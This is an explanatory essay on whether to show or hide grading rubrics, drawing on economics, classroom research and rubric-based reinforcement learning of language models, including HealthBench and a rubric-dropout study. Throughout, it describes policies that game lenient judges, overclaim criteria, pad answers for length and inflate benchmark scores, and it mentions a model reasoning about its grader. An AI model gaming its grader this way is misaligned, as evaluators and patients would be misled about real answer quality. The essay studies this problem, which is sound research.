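$$\frac{\text{test marks from studying}}{\text{test marks from cheating}}+\frac{\text{homework marks from studying}}{\text{homework marks from copying}}\ge 1$$

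where each figure is the number of marks gained per hour. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Even when this condition holds, the teacher must also choose the right weights. In the first case, if the test and homework count equally, an hour of study adds 2 marks to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 marks, which is more than an hour of study adds.

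Most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conclusions apply to a visible rubric. The criteria correspond to the pieces of graded work, and the judge's leniency determines how many points bluffing earns. If a sentence saying that the dose depends on weight gets the same three points as working out the dose, bluffing takes less effort on that criterion. If the same is true of the other criteria, changing their weights won't help, and the developer needs a stricter judge or different criteria. Good criteria can also be satisfied together by a single real improvement. For example, an answer that works from the child's age and weight can meet several of the fever criteria, while a stock phrase usually meets only one.

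The paper also proves that if some scheme in which better marks never hurt can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. Rubric rewards are weighted sums, but the result may not apply to them, because the proof assumes that marks rise smoothly with effort, and a judge's verdict on a criterion is yes or no. That may be why *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got better answers when it gave credit for whole groups of criteria instead of adding up single ones.

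In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, students know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the first assumption and considers people who only partly understand the rule. This is closer to the situation of a policy that learns about its rubric from its grades.

### How a policy differs from a student

Hiding a rubric has less effect as the grader reuses it. In the ten-fact example, the test would have the same four questions every time in training, and the policy would end up much like a student who had been told the questions in advance. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider secrecy fragile even with people, because decisions reveal information about the rule, and a policy receives dozens of such decisions on every question.

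Secrecy also can't motivate a policy the way it motivates Lazear's student, who learns all ten facts because any of them might come up. GRPO reinforces whatever earned points in the current group of answers, so a fact that could have been graded but wasn't has no effect on the update. Hiding a fixed rubric therefore doesn't train the policy to learn the six ungraded facts unless the judge checks them at least some of the time. A possible exception is a model that reasons about its grader, as the late versions of o3 appeared to do in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

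A policy also doesn't weigh the effort of studying against the reward, as a student does. The closest equivalent to a fact that is hard to learn is a criterion the policy rarely meets, because training can't reinforce what the policy never writes. Lazear's advice to announce the test when facts are hard to learn then becomes advice to show the criteria that the policy rarely meets unaided, and to hide the ones it already meets often enough to learn from. Hou and colleagues' RISE-RL does roughly this by showing only a few criteria that the policy often misses.

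Risk aversion is the hardest part of the economics to transfer. The workers in Ederer and colleagues' model balance their effort because they dislike uncertain pay, while GRPO works with average rewards. If the judge marks a random half of the criteria each time, every answer's expected lead over its group is halved, but GRPO cancels uniform changes of scale, so random grading should have almost no effect.

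### Grading a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, a study from August 2026, tested it. The method changes one part of ordinary GRPO training with a hidden rubric:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question.
2. The judge marks every answer against the whole rubric.
3. The software randomly discards a share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the rewards from the rest.
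4. All 16 answers get the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable.
5. The software draws a new selection at the next training step.

Suppose one answer leads its group by six points because it alone met a six-point criterion, and another leads by six because it alone met six one-point criteria. If half the criteria are discarded at random, both lead by three points on average. But the first leads by either six points or none, while the second leads by two to four points in about 78% of draws. The noise is therefore greatest for answers that depend on one criterion. The paper suggests that this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, but presents the idea as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation.

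The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested each policy on questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the answers. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600. A criterion is overclaimed if GPT-4o-mini gives credit for it and Claude doesn't. The last two columns show the scores GPT-4o-mini gave on the full rubrics of the training questions.

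| Model and subject | Claude's score, no dropout | Claude's score, 30% dropped | Claude's score, 50% dropped | Overclaimed, no dropout | Overclaimed, 50% dropped | Full-rubric score, no dropout | Full-rubric score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
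| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 55.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 44.1 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

Dropping half the rubric's criteria at each training step barely changed the score on the full rubric. With dropout, Claude's scores were usually higher and overclaiming was lower, but most of the gaming remained. In science, the largest policy had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

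The peaks were nearly the same. The largest medical policy peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who could identify the best moment to stop would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to developers who can't afford to run the expensive judge throughout training.

Nearly every result comes from a single run. The exception is the 4B medical policy, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The three-point difference between the two runs is at least as large as any medical gain in the table, so those gains may be noise. The science gains are more convincing, especially the seven points for the largest model.

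Real rubrics also contain overlapping criteria, which weakens random selection. In a 16-criterion rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, three criteria concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the software drops eight criteria at random, it removes all three only one time in ten, so the policy nearly always gets some credit for that point. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six settings, but the 2.8-point lead, for the 4B medical policy, is over the weaker of two ordinary runs. If the earlier run of each kind is compared for that policy, ordinary dropout leads by 1.1 points.

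The researchers also tried concentrating the reward on the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. Claude's score for the largest medical policy fell to 27.0, from 28.2 without any change, and overclaiming rose to 42.2%. The researchers suspect the criteria on which answers differ most are often the ones the policy is learning to game.

None of these runs showed the policy any criteria, so they test random grading, not disclosure. A test of disclosure could train one policy with the selected criteria in its prompt, like Lazear's announced exam, and another without them, like a surprise exam. Scoring both policies on the discarded criteria would then show which had learned to meet more of the full set of criteria.

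In either case, the rubric would serve as the syllabus. Lazear's random exam can cover anything worth knowing, but dropout can only select from written criteria.

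## What happens when students and teachers know the criteria

Schools have shared marking criteria for decades, so researchers can study how students and teachers use them. Students who get a rubric usually earn higher marks. When a test carries consequences for teachers, scores on that test often rise faster than scores on other tests of the same subject.

### Students who get the rubric before they write

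A classroom rubric is usually a table that lists the criteria and describes weak, average and strong work on each. It therefore gives more guidance than the yes-or-no criteria that developers use to train models.

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2023 meta-analysis by the same four researchers, which pooled 21 studies comparing students who used a rubric with students who didn't. On average, students with a rubric scored 0.57 standard deviations higher. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for a moderate amount of this bias lowers the figure to 0.45. At that size, the average student with a rubric would outscore about two thirds of the students without one.

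Results varied widely around the average. The researchers estimated that a similar new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.56, a serious harm, to 1.70, a very large benefit. They tested eleven possible explanations, including students' age and gender and the number of criteria, but none accounted for the variation in the main analysis. In a smaller set of studies, secondary students gained far more than primary pupils, but that comparison rests on only a few results. *The impact of rubrics and scripts on self-regulation, self-efficacy and performance* (2023) found that students who already had very high marks gained most from a rubric, so rubrics may be least useful to students who need the most help.

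The 2025 review looked at what the teachers had done. It covers the 15 better-designed studies, and these six show the range.

| Students and task | What came with the rubric | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essays | Teachers explained the criteria and showed students how to revise a draft using rubrics and model essays | 0.92 to 1.62 |
| Elementary-school writing | Pupils underlined key phrases in the rubric, then looked for each one's evidence in their own draft | 0.66 to 0.99 |
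| Secondary-school landscape analysis | Students got feedback on each analysis before trying another | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| High-school writing | Conditions resembled a standardised test | 0.38 |
| University online discussion | Staff posted the rubric in the forum without explaining how to use it | −0.18 to 0.12 |
| Fourth-grade science answers | Teachers explained the rubric, but it covered only the form of an answer | −0.07 to −0.05 |

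In the successful studies, teachers generally explained the rubric, and students then produced work, got feedback on it or checked it themselves, and revised it. Jonsson and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they found it by reading the studies' descriptions and no experiment isolated it. One study of young pupils' writing included all of these steps and still found negative effects (−0.16 and −0.25), perhaps because the rubric was too hard for the pupils to read.

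The online discussion is the closest classroom equivalent of pasting a rubric into a prompt, and it made almost no difference. Untrained models gain far more from a pasted medical rubric, because they don't need it explained and can often copy from it.

### Did the work get better, or only the marks?

A rise in marks is weaker evidence of better work if the marker used the same rubric the students had been given. Neither the meta-analysis nor the later review separated its results by whether students and markers shared a rubric. A student who adds a counter-argument because it is on the rubric may have written a better essay or may have only added a weak paragraph to meet the criterion, and a marker using the same rubric could reward both.

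The fourth-grade science study is slight evidence that children don't readily exploit a rubric. One question asked whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The criteria were to use science words, include all the parts, give a number of details and make sense. These look easy to game, since a pupil could add "molecule" and "solution" without understanding either. Yet scores didn't rise, even though the pupils had the rubric and the researchers marked with it. Jonsson and colleagues think the rubric failed because it offered no help with the science.

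The effects were larger for writing, where the same skills apply to many assignments. In the study closest to a test of knowledge, engineering students received rubrics for six topics. Six of the study's eight effects were about 0.1 or less, and the largest was 0.74.

For this reason, Jonsson and colleagues recommend rubrics that fit a family of similar tasks, and suggest leaving out facts that apply to only one of them. AI developers have instead moved towards criteria written for individual prompts.

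### Complying with the criteria

Some education researchers think that sharing criteria does harm even when marks rise. Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, studied colleges and training after secondary school and argued that explicit objectives and criteria can come to dominate learning. He calls the result "criteria compliance", in which students attend to what the list requires, use surface strategies to supply it, and stop thinking for themselves. He also worries that fixed criteria push everyone towards the same kind of answer.

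Royce Sadler, another critic, doubts that a list of criteria can capture quality. He argues that however carefully someone breaks a judgement into parts, they don't add up to what an experienced marker sees in the whole. He would have students learn what good work is by judging many real examples. His argument closely resembles the finding that a policy can earn credit for more criteria while writing answers that readers without the rubric like less.

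The critics have little data. Jonsson and colleagues describe the case against rubrics as resting mainly on anecdote and personal experience, and Jönsson and Prins, in *Transparency in Assessment*, cite research in which explicit criteria also reduced students' anxiety. But the lack of evidence for harm is only weak reassurance, because experiments that compare marks would mostly miss such harm, since an essay that meets every criterion in a dull and predictable way gets a good mark. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Panadero is an author of two of the seven successful studies in the 2025 review, and he and Jonsson wrote the main rebuttal of the critics.

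No controlled study seems to have tested whether sharing criteria makes students' work more uniform. A teacher could test this by giving two classes the same essay question and only one class the rubric. Software would measure how similar the essays within each class were, and readers who had never seen the rubric would compare essays in pairs and choose the better one.

### Forty words out of eleven thousand

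Research on teachers is stronger, because testing experts can check a score against something other than the test. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2011) uses a vocabulary test to explain the problem. As Education Week (2008) recounts the example, a typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a test has room for perhaps 40. That sample works well as long as nobody prepares for those particular words. A student who knew 20 of the 40 and then learns the rest doubles their score by adding 20 words to a vocabulary of about 11,000.

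Koretz calls the result score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than what they are supposed to represent. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that tests aligned with the curriculum "are not exempt" from it, since teachers can still neglect whatever the test leaves out. To address this problem, *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends redesigned tests, attainable targets, several measures at once and a role for professional judgement.

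Researchers detect score inflation by comparing results on a high-stakes test with results on a second test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for. In the United States, the second test is often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of pupils' achievement. If scores on a state's own test rise much faster than its NAEP scores, part of the rise is probably inflation.

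Kentucky and Texas both gained substantially more on their own tests than on NAEP. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. In Texas, RAND researchers first noticed an odd relationship between state scores and scores on tests they had given in a few schools, then checked the statewide results against NAEP (*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*). Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* later found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

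Richard Phelps disputes that high stakes cause score inflation. The title of his paper, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, refers to a 1980s pattern in which suspiciously many states reported scores above the national average. He reasons that if high stakes were the cause, inflation should be worst in the grades closest to a high-stakes exam, and he considers the evidence for this thin. He points to other possible causes, such as lax test security and cheating by school staff. In rubric training, the counterpart of lax security is a lenient judge.

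### Chicago's two tests

In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the policy researcher Brian Jacob describes unusually good data for studying this question. In the 1996–97 school year, Chicago put 71 elementary schools on probation for low reading scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who scored below a minimum had to attend summer school and retake the test. In autumn 1997 the city held back roughly a fifth of its third-graders.

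Iowa scores then climbed, and by 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than expected from earlier trends and changes in the pupil population. Other Midwestern cities without such a policy had almost no change. So the consequences raised scores on the test they were attached to.

Chicago's pupils also took a state exam with no consequences attached. Compared with earlier trends, the new policy had a large effect on Iowa test scores and little if any on state exam scores, which suggests score inflation. Scores on the two tests rose by about the same amount over the 1990s, which on its own would suggest real learning. But the improvement on the state exam had begun before the policy, and in grades 3 and 6 it didn't speed up afterwards.

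Jacob doesn't choose between these explanations. The Iowa test emphasizes computation and the state exam emphasizes problem-solving, so even real progress could affect the two scores differently. Pupils may also have tried harder on the test that could keep them back a year than on the other.

He then compared gains across question types on the Iowa test for signs of what teachers had concentrated on. Pupils' results improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. The Iowa test gives number concepts and computation a lot of weight, and they are probably easier to teach. Reading questions of every type improved by about 5 points. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, which could not lower their scores because the test has no penalty for guessing. The share of eighth-graders who finished the mathematics paper rose from 58% in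 1994 to nearly 63% in 1998. Guessing explained only a small part of the gains, because pupils also got a larger share of their answers right.

Koretz remarks that better mastery of the tested sample is of no interest unless it reflects mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objects that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something, even if the overall score exaggerates how much mathematics the child knows.

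The two-test comparison can be applied to visible rubrics if there is a baseline, as Jacob's use of earlier trends shows. In an invented example, a policy trained against a hidden rubric gains 1.0 standard deviation on the rubric and 0.4 in ratings by readers who haven't seen it, while a policy trained with the rubric in its prompt gains 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 0.6 for the first policy and 1.0 for the second, so showing the rubric added 0.4 of inflation but also produced slightly better answers. A developer who compared only the gaps would reject the better policy, and one who compared only the rubric scores would put its advantage at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

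### Teaching the subject, the tested part, or the format

Researchers who study teaching to the test distinguish between kinds of preparation that all raise scores. A teacher can teach the whole subject, spend more time on the parts that the test covers, or coach pupils on features of the test itself, for example by showing them how to eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* calls the second kind reallocation within a subject. Koretz told Tes that coaching inflates scores if pupils would do worse when those features of the test changed.

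Each has a counterpart in the fever example. To tell them apart, a stricter judge marks the same answers against the same rubric, and separately the original judge marks them against new criteria on the same subject.

| What raises the score | What the policy does on the fever question | With a stricter judge | With new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the whole subject | Handles a sick child well, including doses of medicines that the rubric never mentions | Gain remains | Gain remains |
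| Learning the tested part | Asks the age, lists the danger signs, works out the dose and avoids aspirin, but gives no better advice on anything else | Gain remains | Gain mostly disappears |
| Coaching on the format | Writes that the dose depends on the child's weight, and gives no dose | Gain disappears | Gain remains if the judge is just as lenient |

A developer needs both checks, because each misses one kind of inflation.

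The distinction also suggests that showing the rubric would likely make it easier for a policy to learn the tested parts and neglect the rest, because the rubric lists what is tested. Coaching depends more on how the judge tends to score, which a policy can still learn when the rubric is hidden. This is an inference from the classroom categories, and no training experiment has measured the three separately.

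### Where the comparison with students fails

A student who checks ten drafts against a rubric that asks for a clear opinion will probably start to state opinions clearly in later essays, even if they only wanted the mark. But a policy that always has the rubric in its prompt can follow every criterion and retain little once the rubric is removed.

The classroom evidence on what students retain is thin, so the contrast shouldn't be overstated. The 2023 meta-analysis lists as open questions the long-term effects of rubrics and whether students carry the skill into another subject with another teacher. The pooled effect for self-regulated learning, roughly the ability to plan and check one's own work, was 0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.60. Students, too, may forget the criteria soon after the course ends.

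Besides the mark, students may care about the subject, want a teacher's respect, or be unwilling to hand in work they know is empty. These motives, which Lazear's model leaves out, may be part of why pupils with an easily gamed science rubric didn't game it. Reinforcement learning gives a policy no separate reward for honesty or for answering the parent's actual question unless someone builds it into the score. Earlier training may have left habits that serve the parent, but thousands of updates against a rubric can weaken them.

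Padding an essay to match 30 criteria is also tedious, and most students would rather not do it. A policy has no similar restraint, so students are a poor guide to how far it will go in gaming a rubric, even if the two start out doing the same thing.

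## Public medical rubrics

AI developers who want a high score on HealthBench, the medical benchmark used in many of the experiments described so far, can download its questions and marking criteria, whereas teachers preparing pupils for a high-stakes exam usually know its format but not its questions.

### What OpenAI released

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI put the data and evaluation methods on GitHub, along with two smaller versions.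 HealthBench Hard contains conversations that models handle badly, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), GPT-4.1 acts as the judge, and the score works like the rubric reward used in training. Wang and colleagues print one of the questions, from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants to improve their posture. Three of its criteria are:

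- +9 for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture;
- +6 for advice to text less and make more calls;
- −5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse.

### How published criteria reach a model

Criteria in a prompt affect the answer the model is writing. Published criteria usually aren't in the prompt when a user asks a question, so they can affect the answer only through what developers did earlier.

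The most direct way for a developer to use public medical rubrics is to train on them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released for testing models, has become a common training set. Zhou et al. and Wang et al. each trained on 4,500 of its 5,000 questions and kept 500 for testing. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics automatically, also uses HealthBench for training experiments, because it is large and earlier researchers had done similar work with it.

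Developers can also copy the style of the criteria. *Rubricon* scores the same answers with its machine-written rubrics and with the physicians' rubrics, then checks whether the two sets rank the answers alike. A developer whose tool does well on this check could produce thousands of new criteria that reward what HealthBench rewards, and searching the training data for HealthBench text would not find them.

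Even a developer who never trains on the criteria can inflate the score by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team has ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each version's score by about one point. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 1.5 points too high. This error grows as the team tries more versions.

Finally, the text can enter training data by accident when a developer collects web pages that quote it. This case is the hardest to detect from outside, and the developer may not know about it either.

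### Gains that shrink away from the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues trained policies with RuscaRL, which shows the rubric early in training and then withdraws it. They tested the policies on 500 held-out HealthBench questions and on three other medical benchmarks. LLMEval-Med, like HealthBench, has mostly open-ended questions, while MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams. Their results table also includes OpenAI's o3 for comparison.

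| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, held-out | 23.4 → 56.4 | 12.5 → 46.0 | 46.9 → 61.1 | 59.8 |
| LLMEval-Med | 48.0 → 65.3 | 30.1 → 46.2 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 78.9 |
| MedQA | 61.8 → 63.5 | 66.8 → 70.7 | 84.2 → 84.8 | 96.0 |
| MedMCQA | 56.3 → 56.5 | 58.0 → 60.7 | 71.3 → 71.9 | 84.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 33.0 points on HealthBench, 17.3 on LLMEval-Med, 1.7 on MedQA and 0.2 on MedMCQA. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gains on the last two to their multiple-choice format. They trained the model on open-ended tasks and included these exams only to check whether the training carried over to a different kind of task.

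That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. HealthBench gives credit for asking about missing details and for telling people when to seek urgent care, and a multiple-choice exam can't measure either. But exams measure medical knowledge, and a policy that had learned a lot of medicine should have done better on them, so most of the 33 points must have come from something other than new knowledge. The policy may have become better at using what it already knew, which would help patients, or it may have learned what HealthBench's criteria tend to reward. The gain on LLMEval-Med shows that some of the improvement extends beyond HealthBench, although a habit of covering more points could raise the score on any open-ended test.

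The 30-billion-parameter model shows how this can mislead someone who compares models by their scores. After training, it beat o3 by 1.3 points on HealthBench but trailed it by 5.7, 11.2 and 12.8 points on the other three tests. The 500 questions were held out of training, but a hospital that chose a model by its HealthBench score would still have picked the one with less medical knowledge.

In some runs, exam scores fell while the HealthBench score rose. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model against a hidden rubric, it gained 33.5 points on HealthBench but lost 7.1 on MedQA and 5.1 on MedMCQA. The same model trained with rubric scaffolding gained slightly on both exams. With the instruction-tuned model, the policy that always saw the rubric lost 3.9 points on each exam, while the hidden-rubric policy scored about the same as before. Showing the rubric therefore had no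 consistent effect on exam scores.

Training on other people's medical rubrics raises HealthBench scores much less than training on HealthBench's own criteria. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against hidden RubricHub rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose by 9.4 points. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model against HealthBench's own criteria, also hidden, and its score rose by 28.6 points with only about a third as many questions. Familiarity with HealthBench's criteria probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Rezaei and colleagues' model gained only 10.4 points even on RubricHub, which it had trained on. The two teams also used different judges and training settings.

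*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) checked whether the HealthBench questions outside the Hard subset were near-copies of the Hard ones. Physicians reuse wording, so a shared phrase in two rubrics isn't enough to show copying. The paper therefore looked for pairs in which both the question and the rubric were very similar, and found few. It concluded that its gains reflect generalisation to new questions within a common rubric framework, not robustness to completely new rubrics. The same limit applies to any study that trains on 4,500 HealthBench questions and tests on the other 500.

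### Questions the policy has practised on

Held-out questions do protect against a policy that remembers individual cases, and Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Throughout training, they used the training judge, Qwen3-32B, to score their policies on 500 HealthBench questions that overlapped with the training data and 500 that did not.

The experiments compared students that first imitated a teacher's finished answers with students that first matched the teacher's word probabilities. On the overlapping questions, the probability-matching students scored higher after reinforcement learning for all three student models. On the held-out questions, they still benefited more from further training for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best runs of each kind finished with similar scores.

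Testing only on practised questions would therefore have shown a clear advantage for the smallest model, but that advantage nearly vanished on new questions. Familiar questions can distort a comparison between training methods as well as raise every score. The paper presents these results as curves, without an average score for each set of questions, so they don't establish how many points familiarity added. The HealthBench scores in its main comparison come from held-out questions.

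### Correcting for length

OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, is also public and tests how well models help clinicians. According to TechTarget, it covers care consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research, and physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, lists HealthBench Professional as having 525 cases.

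OpenAI now corrects the scores on both benchmarks for length. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of a new model, explains that longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, so developers could use length to raise scores without making answers more useful or safer. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line relating score to length. The score of a 2,000-character answer is not adjusted. Each further 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100 on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

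The penalty on HealthBench is about fifteen times the penalty on Consensus. This suggests that physicians' shared criteria reward length far less than the criteria individual physicians wrote for each case. However, OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus, so extra length could not raise their scores much.

The correction changes which models look best. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026):

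| Model | HealthBench, raw | Average characters | HealthBench, corrected | Professional, raw | Professional, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |

On raw HealthBench scores, GPT-5.1 leads and GPT-5.6 Sol comes last. After the correction, GPT-5.1 is last by more than five points.

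The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave answers nearly four times as long after training. OpenAI's length correction would put the untrained model at 20.6 and the trained one at −25.9. The second score means little in itself, because OpenAI fitted the correction to much shorter answers, but even a small fraction of that length penalty would turn the reported gain into a loss.

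OpenAI publishes the size of the length penalty but doesn't include the details in models' prompts. If a developer used the corrected score as a training reward, a policy could still learn the penalty from its grades. It could then raise its score by dropping any advice that earned fewer points than its length took away. On HealthBench, a 500-character explanation of when to call an ambulance would have to earn about three points out of 100 to offset the penalty.

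### Has publication inflated OpenAI's own scores?

The evidence suggests that publishing HealthBench's rubrics did not increase gaming. If it had, HealthBench scores should have risen faster than scores on tests that nobody outside OpenAI has seen, just as state exam scores in Kentucky and Texas rose faster than scores on a federal test of the same subjects. Instead, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the corrected HealthBench score fell from 57.7 to 57.0, while the HealthBench Professional score rose by 14.3 points. OpenAI reports that its internal tests improved by similarly large amounts, and that HealthBench Professional has predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than the older HealthBench has.

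OpenAI believes HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling for the strongest models, where the remaining score differences are mostly noise. Scores that have stopped rising can't show much inflation, so they are only weak evidence that publishing the benchmark did no harm. *InclusionMed* independently reached a similar view after running eight models on eight shortlisted benchmarks. It dropped HealthBench because the benchmark didn't separate the models well enough, but kept HealthBench Professional with the length correction.

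OpenAI also has a large store of unpublished judgements. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. In a separate test, physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these answers with models' answers, 3,500 answers in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. Most developers can't afford checks on that scale and depend on public benchmarks.

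### The case for publishing

The criterion about phone calls in the neck-pain rubric is a good argument for publishing the rubric. Any doctor can read it and ask whether advice to call people instead of texting them deserves two thirds as much credit as treating the pain. Outsiders couldn't have asked this if OpenAI had published only the scores. Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, praised the open data and physician-written criteria to Fierce Healthcare and said he looked forward to including HealthBench in MedHELM.

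Publication also lets other people repeat the measurement. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is a version of the benchmark that anyone can install and run in Inspect, an open framework for testing AI models. Such versions are useful because scores depend on the software as well as the rubrics. When OpenAI updated its implementation of HealthBench in 2026, it had to recompute its older models' scores, and warned that the new scores might differ from those it had published.

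Much of the research on rubric gaming required public criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues could compare how much weight HealthBench and their training rubrics put on avoiding faults because they could read both. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also relied on HealthBench's public criteria to detect the fall in appropriateness.

### Keeping part of the test private

The main argument for withholding criteria is that a high score on a public test may reflect preparation for the test rather than a good doctor's judgement. Benchmark designers have therefore tried to publish enough for others to scrutinize the benchmark while keeping enough private to test models reliably.

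*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, shows that withheld cases can reveal when a system exploits the public ones. It releases 30% of its cases and withholds 70%. The researchers built two systems to exploit the public cases. One added those cases and the experts' recommendations to every prompt and told Gemini 3.5 Flash to use them where they applied. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the ordinary models they tested showed this pattern.

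That eases the concern that models have memorized the answers. It is weaker evidence that they haven't learned what the benchmark's experts prefer, because the private cases come from the same project and a learned preference would raise scores on both portions. A split test would also miss the gains that RuscaRL made on held-out HealthBench questions.

Outside medicine, *GIM* (2026) compared the scores of 47 model configurations on the public and private portions of a general reasoning benchmark. The two portions ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out for doing better on the public portion. Publication had evidently done little to distort the scores by then. The check will need repeating, because later models may train on text that includes the public portion.

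*InclusionMed* includes an entirely private test of 312 diagnostic puzzles adapted from a long-running series of case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A model can't have trained on the benchmark's versions, but it may have trained on the original cases, which the journal published with their diagnoses.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that what people treat as a single problem is at least five, and that a private test set solves only one of them. Some contamination happens during the test itself, for example when a model can search the web for the answers, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. The classification is still unsettled, since two outside coders who followed the paper's manual agreed only weakly, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

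### Fresh questions and canary strings

Another approach is to keep writing new questions. *LiveClin* (2026) draws its questions from recently published case reports, which are less likely to be in a model's training data. It releases a large public set twice a year and runs a smaller private leaderboard every month to detect models that have learned the public set. Two of the private sets, built from reports published in July and August 2025, have 140 items each.

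With so few items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so a monthly check of this size can detect only large jumps. New questions are also expensive because clinicians have to check every one. Rubrics would cost even more, since each conversation needs about ten new criteria. If the same physicians write the new rubrics under the same instructions, a policy that has learned those physicians' preferences will do well on the new questions too.

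A canary string takes much less work. It is a long random code that a benchmark's designers put in every file they release. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to complete the code, because a model that does so has almost certainly trained on one of the files. The method fails if a web page quotes the criteria without the code, or if a developer doesn't search for the code. It also doesn't prevent deliberate use. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained on HealthBench's criteria and described exactly how in their paper.
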